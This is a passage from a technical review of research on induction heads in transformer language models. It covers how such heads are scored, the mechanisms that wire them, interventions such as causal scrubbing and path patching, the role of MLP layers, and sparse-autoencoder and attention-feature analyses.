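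The cut-off could also exclude some early heads, because Bansal and colleagues read the positions from a heatmap and give no numerical threshold for a high score. But a looser cut-off would probably add later heads, because it would include more function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found to be slightly deeper than induction heads. Neither effect easily explains why the *strongest* heads in OPT-66B start in such late layers.

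This leaves the model itself as the most likely explanation, but the effects of its architecture and training are hard to separate. The difference may come from how a model represents position. OPT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, whereas Anthropic's models, Pythia and Llama handle position inside the attention layers. This would fit Lieberum's observation that the heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly start around the middle. It fits less well with Yin and Steinhardt, who describe GPT-2 and Pythia in the same terms. OPT-66B also has more layers than any other model in the table and was trained on different data. Training two models that differ only in how they represent position would be a convincing test.

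### Shared keys and local attention

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, 12 heads share two sets. Each head still has its own queries and attention pattern, so the prefix-matching score still works. Induction heads might come in groups, since heads that share a set of keys have access to the same information about previous tokens.

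Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models with the three Pythia models, which use standard attention. Each test sequence contained a pair A B among random tokens and ended with a second A. A head's score was its attention from the final A to B. High scores were scattered across the layers of the larger Pythia models but concentrated in the middle layers of the larger Qwen models. Removing two to six heads in the Qwen models caused 80% of the possible damage to the prediction, compared with 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

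Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Llama-3-8B contradicts at least part of the claim, because it also uses grouped-query attention but its high-scoring heads are spread over various layers. The Pythia-160M result also looks odd, because the model's loss was 7.7 nats worse than chance, and a model that could not use the repetition at all should do about as well as chance. The test may not have suited that model.

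Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one shorter vector per token. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a 192-head model of this type and found five induction heads, all in layer 12, with the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that sharing one compressed vector makes it more efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer. This may be right, but Anthropic's attention-only models also have their induction heads in a single layer, though they don't compress keys and values this way. Five heads is a small sample to generalise from, and the test used short children's stories, on which cruder copying heads can also score well.

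A count of induction heads based on short repeated blocks may include heads that cannot continue a passage repeated several pages later. Anthropic's larger models contain both ordinary heads and local heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance. In Olsson and colleagues' test, the repeated block has 25 tokens, so the nearest correct target is 24 positions back, and a local head with a wider window could score well. With a block of 1,000 tokens, the same head would score zero unless its window covered the whole block.

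### Heads that match but score negatively on copying

Olsson and colleagues noticed that a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. They call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and list them among their unexplained observations. These heads fail the copying test, so they do not count as induction heads under the definition.

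A negative copying score does not establish that a head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, although the name suggests that it does. The score reflects only the attended token's share of the logit increases. If that share runs from 0 to 1, rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 makes every share below one half negative. Suppose a head attends to "river" and, after the mean is subtracted, raises "river" and two other tokens by 1 each. The share is one third and the score is about −0.33, even though the head made "river" more likely relative to the average token. A head that suppresses "river" would score −1, but so would one that leaves "river" at the average and raises other tokens.

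Some of these heads may well suppress the attended token, a behaviour called copy suppression that researchers have since described in GPT-2 small. The score alone does not show which of Anthropic's heads do this. The maps of OPT-66B do not identify suppressing heads in that model either, because Bansal and colleagues scored copying on a scale from 0 to 1, where a suppressing head gets a score near zero.

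Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, and Pouw and colleagues all select heads by prefix matching alone, so their counts may include heads that match correctly but fail to copy. Crosbie and Shutova say that they use the prefix-matching score as a proxy, and that confirming a true induction head requires analyzing its mechanism. Their figure of roughly 30 heads in Llama-3-8B is therefore best read as the number of strong prefix matchers, of which an unknown share are true induction heads.

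## How large models build the matching pattern, and what MLP layers add

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right position, but not whether it does this through the toy mechanism, the two-head arrangement found in two-layer models. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien says that people often treat the toy mechanism and the scores on random tokens as one definition, and wrongly conclude that researchers understand how induction heads work in large models. Variengien thinks it is overly optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its behaviour on random tokens alone.

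Later reviews are also cautious. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence for large models as mainly behavioural, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states only that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

To show that a head uses the toy mechanism, researchers need evidence that its keys depend on what an earlier head wrote about the previous token. They can look for this dependence in the weights, or intervene in the running model and observe the effect.

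### The QK eigenvalue trace

Olsson and colleagues designed a test that isolates the part of a head's QK circuit that runs through previous-token heads. For each head from the second layer on, the steps are:

1. On an example text, measure how much attention each earlier head $k$ pays to the previous token, on average. Call this $p_k$.
2. For each earlier head, compute $M_k = W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{(k)}\, W_E$, where the columns of $W_E$ are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
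3. Add these matrices together, weighted by $p_k$, to get $M = \sum_k p_k M_k$.
4. Take the trace of $M$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues.

Each entry of $M_k$ is an attention score between the current token and a token that head $k$ has copied to a later position. The diagonal entry for "Mr" is the "Mr"-to-"Mr" term from the toy mechanism. The trace therefore sums how strongly each token in the vocabulary matches itself.

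A large positive trace suggests matching but doesn't prove it, because the trace ignores the entries off the diagonal. A matrix with 4 in every entry has the same trace as one with 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first gives every position the same score, which has no effect after the softmax, while the second gives higher scores only to exact matches.

Olsson and colleagues plotted the trace for their models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they checked it against prefix-matching scores only in small attention-only models. The trace formula feeds token embeddings directly into both heads and skips every MLP layer, so a head in a large model could match perfectly on an MLP's output and still have a low trace.

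Wang's map of GPT-2 and Pythia also shows that a single link between two heads is weak evidence on its own. K-composition is significantly stronger than randomly oriented weights would give in 55% of head pairs in GPT-2 small and 84% in Pythia-6.9B. Wang therefore compared each pair with others the same number of layers apart, and kept only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads in GPT-2 small.

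The toy mechanism's wiring appears in GPT-2 small under this stricter comparison. Head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero), a previous-token head, ranks first among the heads that could feed the keys of each of the model's five induction heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines its link to one of the five, head 5.5. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-2 small, at least, has the connection that the toy mechanism requires, but with 124 million parameters it is not a large model.

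### How much the toy mechanism explains in two layers

Interventions test the mechanism more directly, but researchers have run the most detailed ones on two-layer models without MLPs. In the test described earlier, Adam Scherlis at Redwood Research replaced attention weights with idealised ones, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution to the loss unexplained.

The missing quarter implies that the induction head also attends to useful positions that neither rule picks out. Scherlis also found that the OV circuit copies tokens with similar meanings as well as the attended token itself. But this test provides little evidence about how the model normally produces the attention pattern, because it supplies the pattern by hand.

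Causal scrubbing tests the wiring. Researchers state which inputs to a head matter, replace all its other inputs with values from an unrelated text, and check whether the model still predicts as well. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the model has two layers of eight heads. Replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, on tokens chosen because induction tends to help after them. The researchers then gave the heads back only the inputs that the toy mechanism needs, and measured how much of the 0.053 difference they recovered:

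- Values from the token embeddings alone recovered 90%.
- Keys from the previous-token head alone recovered 79%.
- Queries from the token embeddings alone recovered 51%.
- All three restrictions together recovered 35%.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, also at Redwood Research. Path patching treats the model as a collection of paths from input tokens to the output. The paths that are thought to matter process the original text, and all the others process a different text. The toy mechanism explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. The two projects appear to have used the same model, since the same three heads play the same roles in both, so this is not quite an independent replication.

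Both projects then allowed the induction heads more inputs, in roughly the same order:

| Inputs allowed | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Toy mechanism only | 35% | 28.2% |
| Also other first-layer heads reading the same positions | 62% | 48.6% |
| Also matching on the last three tokens | 76% | 55.2% |
| Also first-layer attention that varies with the text | 91% | – |
| Also paths for copying without a match | – | 73.5% |

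The path-patching figures are lower partly because the measure is stricter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added up the size of the error on each token, and they included all tokens, not just those where induction tends to help. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so better predictions on some tokens could cancel worse ones on others.

Some of the additions hardly change the algorithm. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier copies of it. At "Democratic", for example, one head attends to every earlier "Democratic". All the copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is nearly the same as if it had attended only to the current token. The induction heads seem to have learned to use this output as a second version of the token's identity, alongside the original embedding. They still match the current token against an earlier one, but through more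 connections than the toy mechanism includes.

Other additions depart from it. The heads match on up to three tokens, and the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". One of the induction heads also attends to tokens that tend to recur in general, such as names, even without a match, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. The errors they report imply that, before they added paths for parroting, their explanation covered about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only about 46% on text where copying an earlier token helps for any reason.

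The measure that gives 35% can also be negative or exceed 100%, so the result does not mean that the toy mechanism accounts for a third of what these heads do. The 35% also combines the losses from three separate restrictions. Multiplying their individual results of 90%, 79% and 51% gives about 36%, close to the result for all three together. Variengien believes the toy mechanism is probably still the best short description of these heads, but does not know whether it is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of what they do.

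Even so, the result suggests that induction may be harder to trace in larger models. This model had only 16 heads and no MLPs, yet its induction heads drew useful information from several heads in the layer below. A head halfway through a 40-layer model can draw on hundreds of earlier heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did use path patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but they studied how it completes ranges of numbers rather than induction.

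### Other wirings for the same behaviour

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of induction heads that use position instead of a previous-token head. Suppose "Mr Dursley" occupies positions 10 and 11, and "Mr" appears again at position 50. At position 50, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Mr" and copies its position, 10, into the residual stream. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "Dursley" at position 11.

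This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the induction head's query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both mechanisms for two-layer models. They produce the same attention pattern on repeated random tokens, so the prefix-matching score cannot distinguish them. An intervention could, because the toy mechanism needs information that a previous-token head wrote at "Dursley", while the position-based version needs information that a different head wrote at the second "Mr".

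The position-based version relies on position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has. Anthropic's models don't have them, so Olsson and colleagues concluded that those models couldn't use this version. Pythia doesn't have them either, but Wang found that its residual stream still carries some information about position.

Wang also removed two directions from the residual stream of six models. These directions carry a lot of information about position and little about token identity. Removing them destroyed 82 to 96% of the models' ability to predict repeated random tokens. This does not show that induction heads in all six models use position directly, because previous-token heads also need position to find the token before the current one. The removal also damaged the models' predictions on ordinary text. In the three Pythia models, loss on such text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing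 uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so little of what these models had learned can have survived. The result is more informative for the three GPT-2 models, where loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes another wiring in masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. A masked position has no token of its own to match, so first-layer heads copy in the identity of its left and right neighbours. Induction heads in the next layer match these to the same neighbours elsewhere, using earlier heads' output in both their queries and their keys. Removing the head that reads the left neighbour shifts the prediction towards the answer suggested by the right neighbour, and vice versa.

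### Interventions in larger models

Few experiments in larger models directly test the connection between the previous-token head and the induction head. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) comes close. It treats induction as a two-step path, from a token to its successor, then from the successor to the token's later copy. It cuts this path in both pretrained and fine-tuned models by replacing the successor's key at the second step. The method changes the key in all heads at once, so it can test whether a model relies on the path without first identifying the heads, but it cannot show which heads are responsible.

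Wang's ablations suggest that even in GPT-2 small, the known induction heads are only part of the circuit. Wang grouped the model's heads by how strongly their weights connect them, and one group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Wang then measured how much lower the loss was on the second copy of a random block than on the first. Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages reduced this difference by 60.8%. Doing the same to all 30 heads reduced it by 94.7%, while doing it to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers reduced it by a median of 1.9%.

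Some of the other 25 heads may supply the induction heads with information, while others may do some copying themselves. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Similar experiments worked in models up to Pythia-2.8B, but the group in those experiments could include more than half the heads in a layer, which makes it less useful for finding a specific mechanism.

Attention patterns also show that some heads in modern models do more than the toy mechanism describes. When a token has appeared several times with different continuations, a head that matches only on that token's identity should give every continuation the same score. Saanum (2025) found in *Not induction heads created equal* that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B prefer the most recent continuation and others the earliest. Some also take into account which tokens came before the match. A head that prefers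 the earliest or most recent continuation needs information about position or order, and a head that uses earlier tokens needs keys that contain more than the identity of a single previous token. These heads may still use K-composition with a previous-token head, but that alone can't explain either behavior.

The heads that score well may also not be the only way a model can produce the behaviour. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the identified induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models that were predicting synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion still did somewhat better than chance.

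### What earlier MLP layers do to the match

Induction does not require MLP layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves them out of its two-layer model because they don't help with the task, which is to recall the label paired with an item earlier in the sequence. But in models that have MLPs, they can change what the induction head matches.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that subtracted each token's original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model predicted very slightly better without the embeddings. The first MLP layer had evidently already written a version of each token's identity that later layers could use instead.

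GPT-2 small may need this second version because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If the embedding went straight to the output, the score for "Francisco" after "San" would have to equal the score for "San" after "Francisco". The first MLP layer can break that symmetry. Models with separate matrices don't have this problem, so their first MLP layer may matter less.

The experiment also shows the limits of reading weights. On Wang's map, heads in every layer of GPT-2 small have stronger-than-chance connections to the token embeddings, yet the model does just as well when the embeddings are gone by the end of the first layer.

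*Copy Suppression* uses an "effective embedding", which is what the residual stream would contain after the first MLP layer if no information had come from other tokens. It depends only on the token, so one can compute it for the whole vocabulary. Using it in place of $W_E$ in the eigenvalue trace should make the test fairer for GPT-2 small. The approach doesn't extend far beyond the first MLP layer, because later MLP layers also receive information that attention heads brought from other positions. Head 4.11, the previous-token head that feeds GPT-2 small's induction heads, reads the residual stream after four MLP layers, so what it copies from "Mr" may include much more than the token's identity, such as the fact that a name will follow.

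This could let induction heads match words instead of tokens, or treat capitalised and lower-case forms of a word alike. Random-token tests would not reveal it, because an exact repeat should match whether a head compares token identities or something more abstract. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, are one way to find out what a head is comparing.

A more direct test would be to remove or patch each MLP layer in turn and score the heads for prefix matching again. No such experiment appears to have been published for GPT-2, Pythia or larger models. Removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small would probably ruin prefix matching, but only because many later components rely on that layer to identify the token. Patching only the MLP output that reaches an induction head's keys, and leaving its queries and the rest of the model unchanged, would give better evidence of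 how the match works.

### What later MLP layers do with the output

Later MLP layers can still change the prediction after an induction head copies a token. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, one head scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They guess that later layers need to process the head's output further before it raises the right token's logit.

Later MLPs also adjust how confident the prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small, which spread out or narrow the distribution over next tokens without favouring any particular token. These neurons respond strongly when a sequence repeats, and changing the induction heads' output changes how the neurons respond. An induction head could therefore affect the loss through these neurons, and its copying score would not measure that effect.

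The neurons don't seem to depend on which token the induction head has copied. When the researchers replaced the top induction head's output with its average output during induction, the activation of one entropy neuron fell only from about 9 to about 8. The average no longer identifies the token, but it can still indicate that induction is happening. This example changed only one head's output, so other heads may still have supplied information about the token. The paper suggests that later heads and MLPs relay the signal, perhaps only when an induction head and a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token are both active.

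### How removing a head can disturb an unrelated MLP

MLP layers also make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. In an attention-only model with all attention patterns held fixed, the logits are a sum of terms, and removing a head subtracts the terms that involve it. With MLPs, the effect of removing a head depends on what the other components write to the residual stream.

Replacing an attention head's output with zero can shift the effective bias of MLP neurons, as Olsson and colleagues warn. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. A head adds 2 to the input on every text, and the rest of the model adds between −1 and 1. The total, including the bias, ranges from 0 to 2, so the neuron can respond to differences between texts. With the head's output set to zero, the total ranges from −2 to 0 and the neuron never fires. The loss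 may rise considerably even though the head gave the neuron no information about the text. Replacing the head's output with its average would leave this neuron unaffected, which is a good reason to prefer averages to zeros in models with MLPs.

Removing heads one at a time can also make two important heads look unimportant, because an MLP may use information from both but work reasonably well with either one.

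Freezing the attention patterns, as Olsson and colleagues did in their main ablations, also makes the toy mechanism harder to find. The previous-token head mainly changes where the induction head attends. If researchers record the attention patterns before removing the previous-token head and reuse them afterwards, the induction head will still attend to the right place. Comparing the result with an ordinary ablation, in which later attention patterns can change, would therefore help find heads that supply the matching information. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models.

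Crosbie and Shutova avoided some of the side effects of removing whole heads by blocking only the induction pattern in each head's attention. On one pattern-recognition task, blocking it in the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for removing the heads completely. Most of the damage on that task therefore seems to come from losing the match rather than from disturbing unrelated MLPs.

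## Splitting head outputs into features with sparse autoencoders

In most of the experiments so far, researchers score, patch or remove whole attention heads. But a head can do several unrelated jobs or share a job with other heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and estimated that about 90% of them do at least two different jobs.

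A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector, here the outputs of an attention layer's heads, as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing the layer has computed, such as "the next token is 'board', because 'board' followed this token earlier", whichever heads computed it.

### From head outputs to features

At each position, head $k$ averages the value vectors $W_V x_j$ of the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Call the result $z_k$. In GPT-2 small, each $z_k$ has 64 entries, and joining the 12 heads of a layer end to end gives a vector $z$ with 768. The autoencoder's encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$,

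$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^T z + c_i)$

and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$z = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed direction of length 1, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training keeps $\varepsilon$ small but penalises active features, so most $f_i$ are zero on any given token. In most layers of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues used 24,576 features, and on average no more than 21 were active at once.

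Since each head has a fixed place in $z$, one can cut $d_i$ into one slice per head, $d_{i,k}$, and give head $k$ a share of the feature:

$h_{i,k} = \|d_{i,k}\| \, / \, \sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|$

In a layer with three heads and two entries per head, a feature might have the decoder vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.64, 0.48, 0, 0). The three heads' slices have lengths 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so their shares of the total length are 43%, 57% and 0%.

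These shares depend only on the autoencoder's weights. For a particular text, one can split the encoder's sum $w_i^T z$ by head in the same way. Suppose the first two heads each contribute 0.7 and $c_i$ is −1. The feature's activation is then 0.4, but removing either head would reduce it to zero. Someone who removed the heads one at a time could conclude that each was responsible for the whole feature.

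One can also split a head's contribution by the positions it attends to, which shows the earlier tokens that activated the feature. Kissane and colleagues call both versions direct feature attribution.

### Induction features

Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on every attention layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of Google's Gemma-2B, and the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model with MLPs. In all three models, they found induction features, each tied to a particular next token. The one they studied most closely, a "board" feature in GELU-2L, activates on the second "black" in "black board ... black".

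The feature stayed off after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token, but came on when the prompt had mentioned a chalkboard earlier. When the researchers removed the feature, 82% of the total rise in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. Head 1.6, a known induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. At low activations the feature was less specific, and it also responded to looser kinds of repetition.

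The researchers then found 586 similar features in which head 1.6 had a share of at least 60%. For each feature, they identified the token whose logit it raised most. They checked whether the feature was off before the first occurrence of a pair ending in that token and on before later occurrences of the same pair. This pattern held more than 60% of the time for 450 of the 586 features, compared with 3 of 500 features largely unrelated to the head. Kissane and colleagues note that *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found this family of features.

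### Two heads that only looked redundant

GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem to do the same thing, including heads 5.1 and 5.5 in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features to which each head contributed the largest share. Those for head 5.1 were mostly active where at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as in "A B C ... A B", where C comes next. This suggested that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5.

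They tested the idea without the autoencoder, first on random tokens. Head 5.1's prefix-matching score was below 0.3 with a single matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one. They then took real text in which two or more tokens matched and replaced one with a random token, leaving only a single match. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Head 5.1's direct effect on the correct logit also rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.

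This is good evidence that the two heads differ in a way that the usual test on repeated blocks would miss. But it covers only two of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, and heads in other models may not differ in the same way. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, both induction heads used longer matches. Saanum found that some heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B take earlier tokens into account, which suggests that larger models also have heads that use longer matches.

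### Replacing the whole attention layer

These features describe what an attention layer writes, but not why its heads attended where they did. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a replacement layer called Lorsa, meant to capture both. Lorsa learns to predict the original layer's output from the same input, using thousands of small heads that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, and only the 64 most active contribute at each position.

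One Lorsa head performs the toy induction mechanism only for the word "you". Its queries respond to features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with". Its keys respond to features for "you" that also record which token came before it, and its output raises the logit of "you".

He et al. traced the "you" head's output almost equally to two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7. Both perform induction, but head 5.0 contributes more than six times as much to it overall. Head 5.0 also contributes far more than any head in layer 8, where Venkatesh found the dominant induction head in the same model, Pythia-160M. This is another reason to doubt Venkatesh's result.

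It is less clear how often the original heads share a job. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, but in their appendix they give the figure as about half. Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The "you" head would not qualify, because both original heads perform recognizable induction on their own.

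Lorsa also learns its own query and key weights, so a Lorsa head may match tokens differently from the original heads. When He and colleagues fixed these weights to the original ones, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They interpret this as a sign that Lorsa had learned something the original weights do not contain. In a two-layer model, they combined Lorsa with a similar replacement for the MLPs and recovered an induction circuit. But in their early attempts they found no Lorsa heads that feed each other's queries or keys, so Lorsa has not yet shown the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads in larger models.

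### Pairs of query and key features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, kept the original heads and broke down their attention scores instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the stream at the current position is a sum of features with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and the stream at an earlier position is a similar sum with activations $a'_j$. The score between the two positions then expands to

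$\sum_i \sum_j a_i a'_j \; d_i^T W_{QK} d_j \; + \; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature in the query with one in the key. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already used this expansion on a small model that plays the board game Othello.

Kamath and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They found three steps:

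1. At "Sally", a small set of heads attends to the first "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature in the query interacts with a "title before a name" feature in the key. These heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Some of the feature pairs favour any name, and others favour names of aunts and uncles.
3. The OV circuits of these heads turn "Sally" into "say Sally", which raises its logit.

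To test the second step, the researchers chose the heads that contributed most to it, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They then scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in those heads' keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

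This resembles the toy mechanism, since one set of heads labels "Sally" and another attends to tokens with that label. But the label covers uncles as well as aunts, so the heads match tokens partly by meaning, as concept induction heads do. The heads in the first step also seem to attend to a title rather than simply to the previous token. However, Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position on attention, so position may matter here too.

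They found a more literal match in "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". At the second "Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key. "Name of aunt or uncle" features in the query and key also interact. Pairs that mix the two kinds of feature contribute little, so the heads seem to run two independent checks and add the results. A token that passes both checks gets a higher score than a token that passes only one.

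Luger and colleagues used the same method on the rhyming head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair of features is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies as in literal induction, turning "this is a line break" into "say a line break", so the looser match changes only where it attends.

### Errors, dictionary size and many small terms

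The reconstructions are imperfect. For layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which contains heads 5.1 and 5.5, the autoencoder recovers 85% of the loss increase caused by setting the layer's output to zero. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by 0.2 nats, substituting the reconstruction would still raise it by 0.03. The figure for Gemma-2B is 75%. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing is a harsh baseline. It makes a reconstruction look better than a comparison with average outputs might.

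Errors can also build up when researchers trace a computation through several layers. Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream partly because error terms came to dominate the results with the alternatives they tried. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that removing the residual-stream error terms from one kind of feature circuit severely disrupts the model. The interpretable part of such a circuit therefore depends on error terms that remain unexplained.

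The number of induction features depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. GELU-2L's autoencoder has 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it could not give every token its own induction feature even if it learned nothing else. Luger and colleagues argue that copying is better understood as a single behaviour, which attention-output autoencoders and Lorsa split up because each feature can write in only one direction. This is a strong objection to treating GELU-2L's 450 induction features as separate mechanisms. They are more like entries in a table that head 1.6 implements as a whole.

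A bigger dictionary may not help, because many of its features may be dead, meaning they never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions. They cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a million-feature autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B by starting features in the directions the outputs use and changing the optimizer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists sensitivity to training settings among the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

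In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up a model's weights instead of its activations. They tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces they found in attention layers typically spanned several heads, and features split less than with the activation-based methods they compared. An earlier method of this type had identified induction heads in a toy model. The 2026 case studies cover previous-token behaviour but not induction, so it is unclear whether the approach would represent copying as a single piece in a language model.

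Attention scores are also hard to break down because each can involve many pairs of features. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single score has 10,000 pairs, and a short list of the largest can leave out much of the total. In a name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found that eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in one part of a head's score. Kamath and colleagues call even their two-check account of "Aunt Mary Sue" a dramatic oversimplification because other pairs also contribute, including some that reflect a general preference for names.

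Explaining individual examples may also miss the rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it worked for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

The softmax causes a further problem because a head's attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others. If "Mr" has been followed by both "Dursley" and "Potter", and the head attends more to "Dursley", the feature pairs that produced the score for "Dursley" do not explain why "Potter" got less attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute both scores, but they still have to search by hand for the terms that lowered the score for "Potter".

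## Heads that copy meaning instead of exact tokens

The heads that completed "Aunt Sally" in Claude Haiku 3.5 matched partly on meaning. Olsson and colleagues had already seen similar behaviour in their 13-billion-parameter model, in heads that also pass the random-token test. They describe three examples:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
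| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Template matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the opening of *Harry Potter* was used as a test, with its first few sentences repeated at the end, the literal copying head helped predict names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son" and the repeated sentences. It did this each time by attending to the earlier occurrence.

In one test of the translation head, the model reads the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model reads a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. The languages differ in word order, so the head's attention jumps around instead of moving steadily forward.

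The test for the template-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number identifies which of four templates the line follows, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head mostly attends to earlier lines with the same template, and often skips lines that share a word but follow a different one. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. If the four templates were equally likely, spreading attention evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there.

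The template task requires an abstract match, but the head can copy a digit that is already in the text. In translation, the output must also differ from the attended word, which is in the wrong language. This may be why the translation head has such a low copying score.

These observations could support three different claims:

- One head does both jobs, copying exact tokens in some texts and meanings in others.
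- Different heads do each job.
- The same algorithm does both, but runs on more abstract inputs when it copies meaning.

The claim about a shared algorithm is compatible with either of the other claims, because a single head could run the algorithm on both kinds of input, or two groups of heads could each run it on one kind. The three examples support only the claim that one head can do both kinds of copying. Olsson and colleagues chose the examples by hand and did not remove the heads, so the examples don't show how much the model depends on those heads.

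### Heads that link related words

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word. If a text mentions a nice pen used for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and make "nice" or "writing" more likely. They tested ten relations in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads. Three were grammatical: subject and predicate, predicate and object, and modifier and modified word. The other seven were part-of, compare, used-for, feature-of, hyponym-of (being a kind of something), evaluate-for and conjunction.

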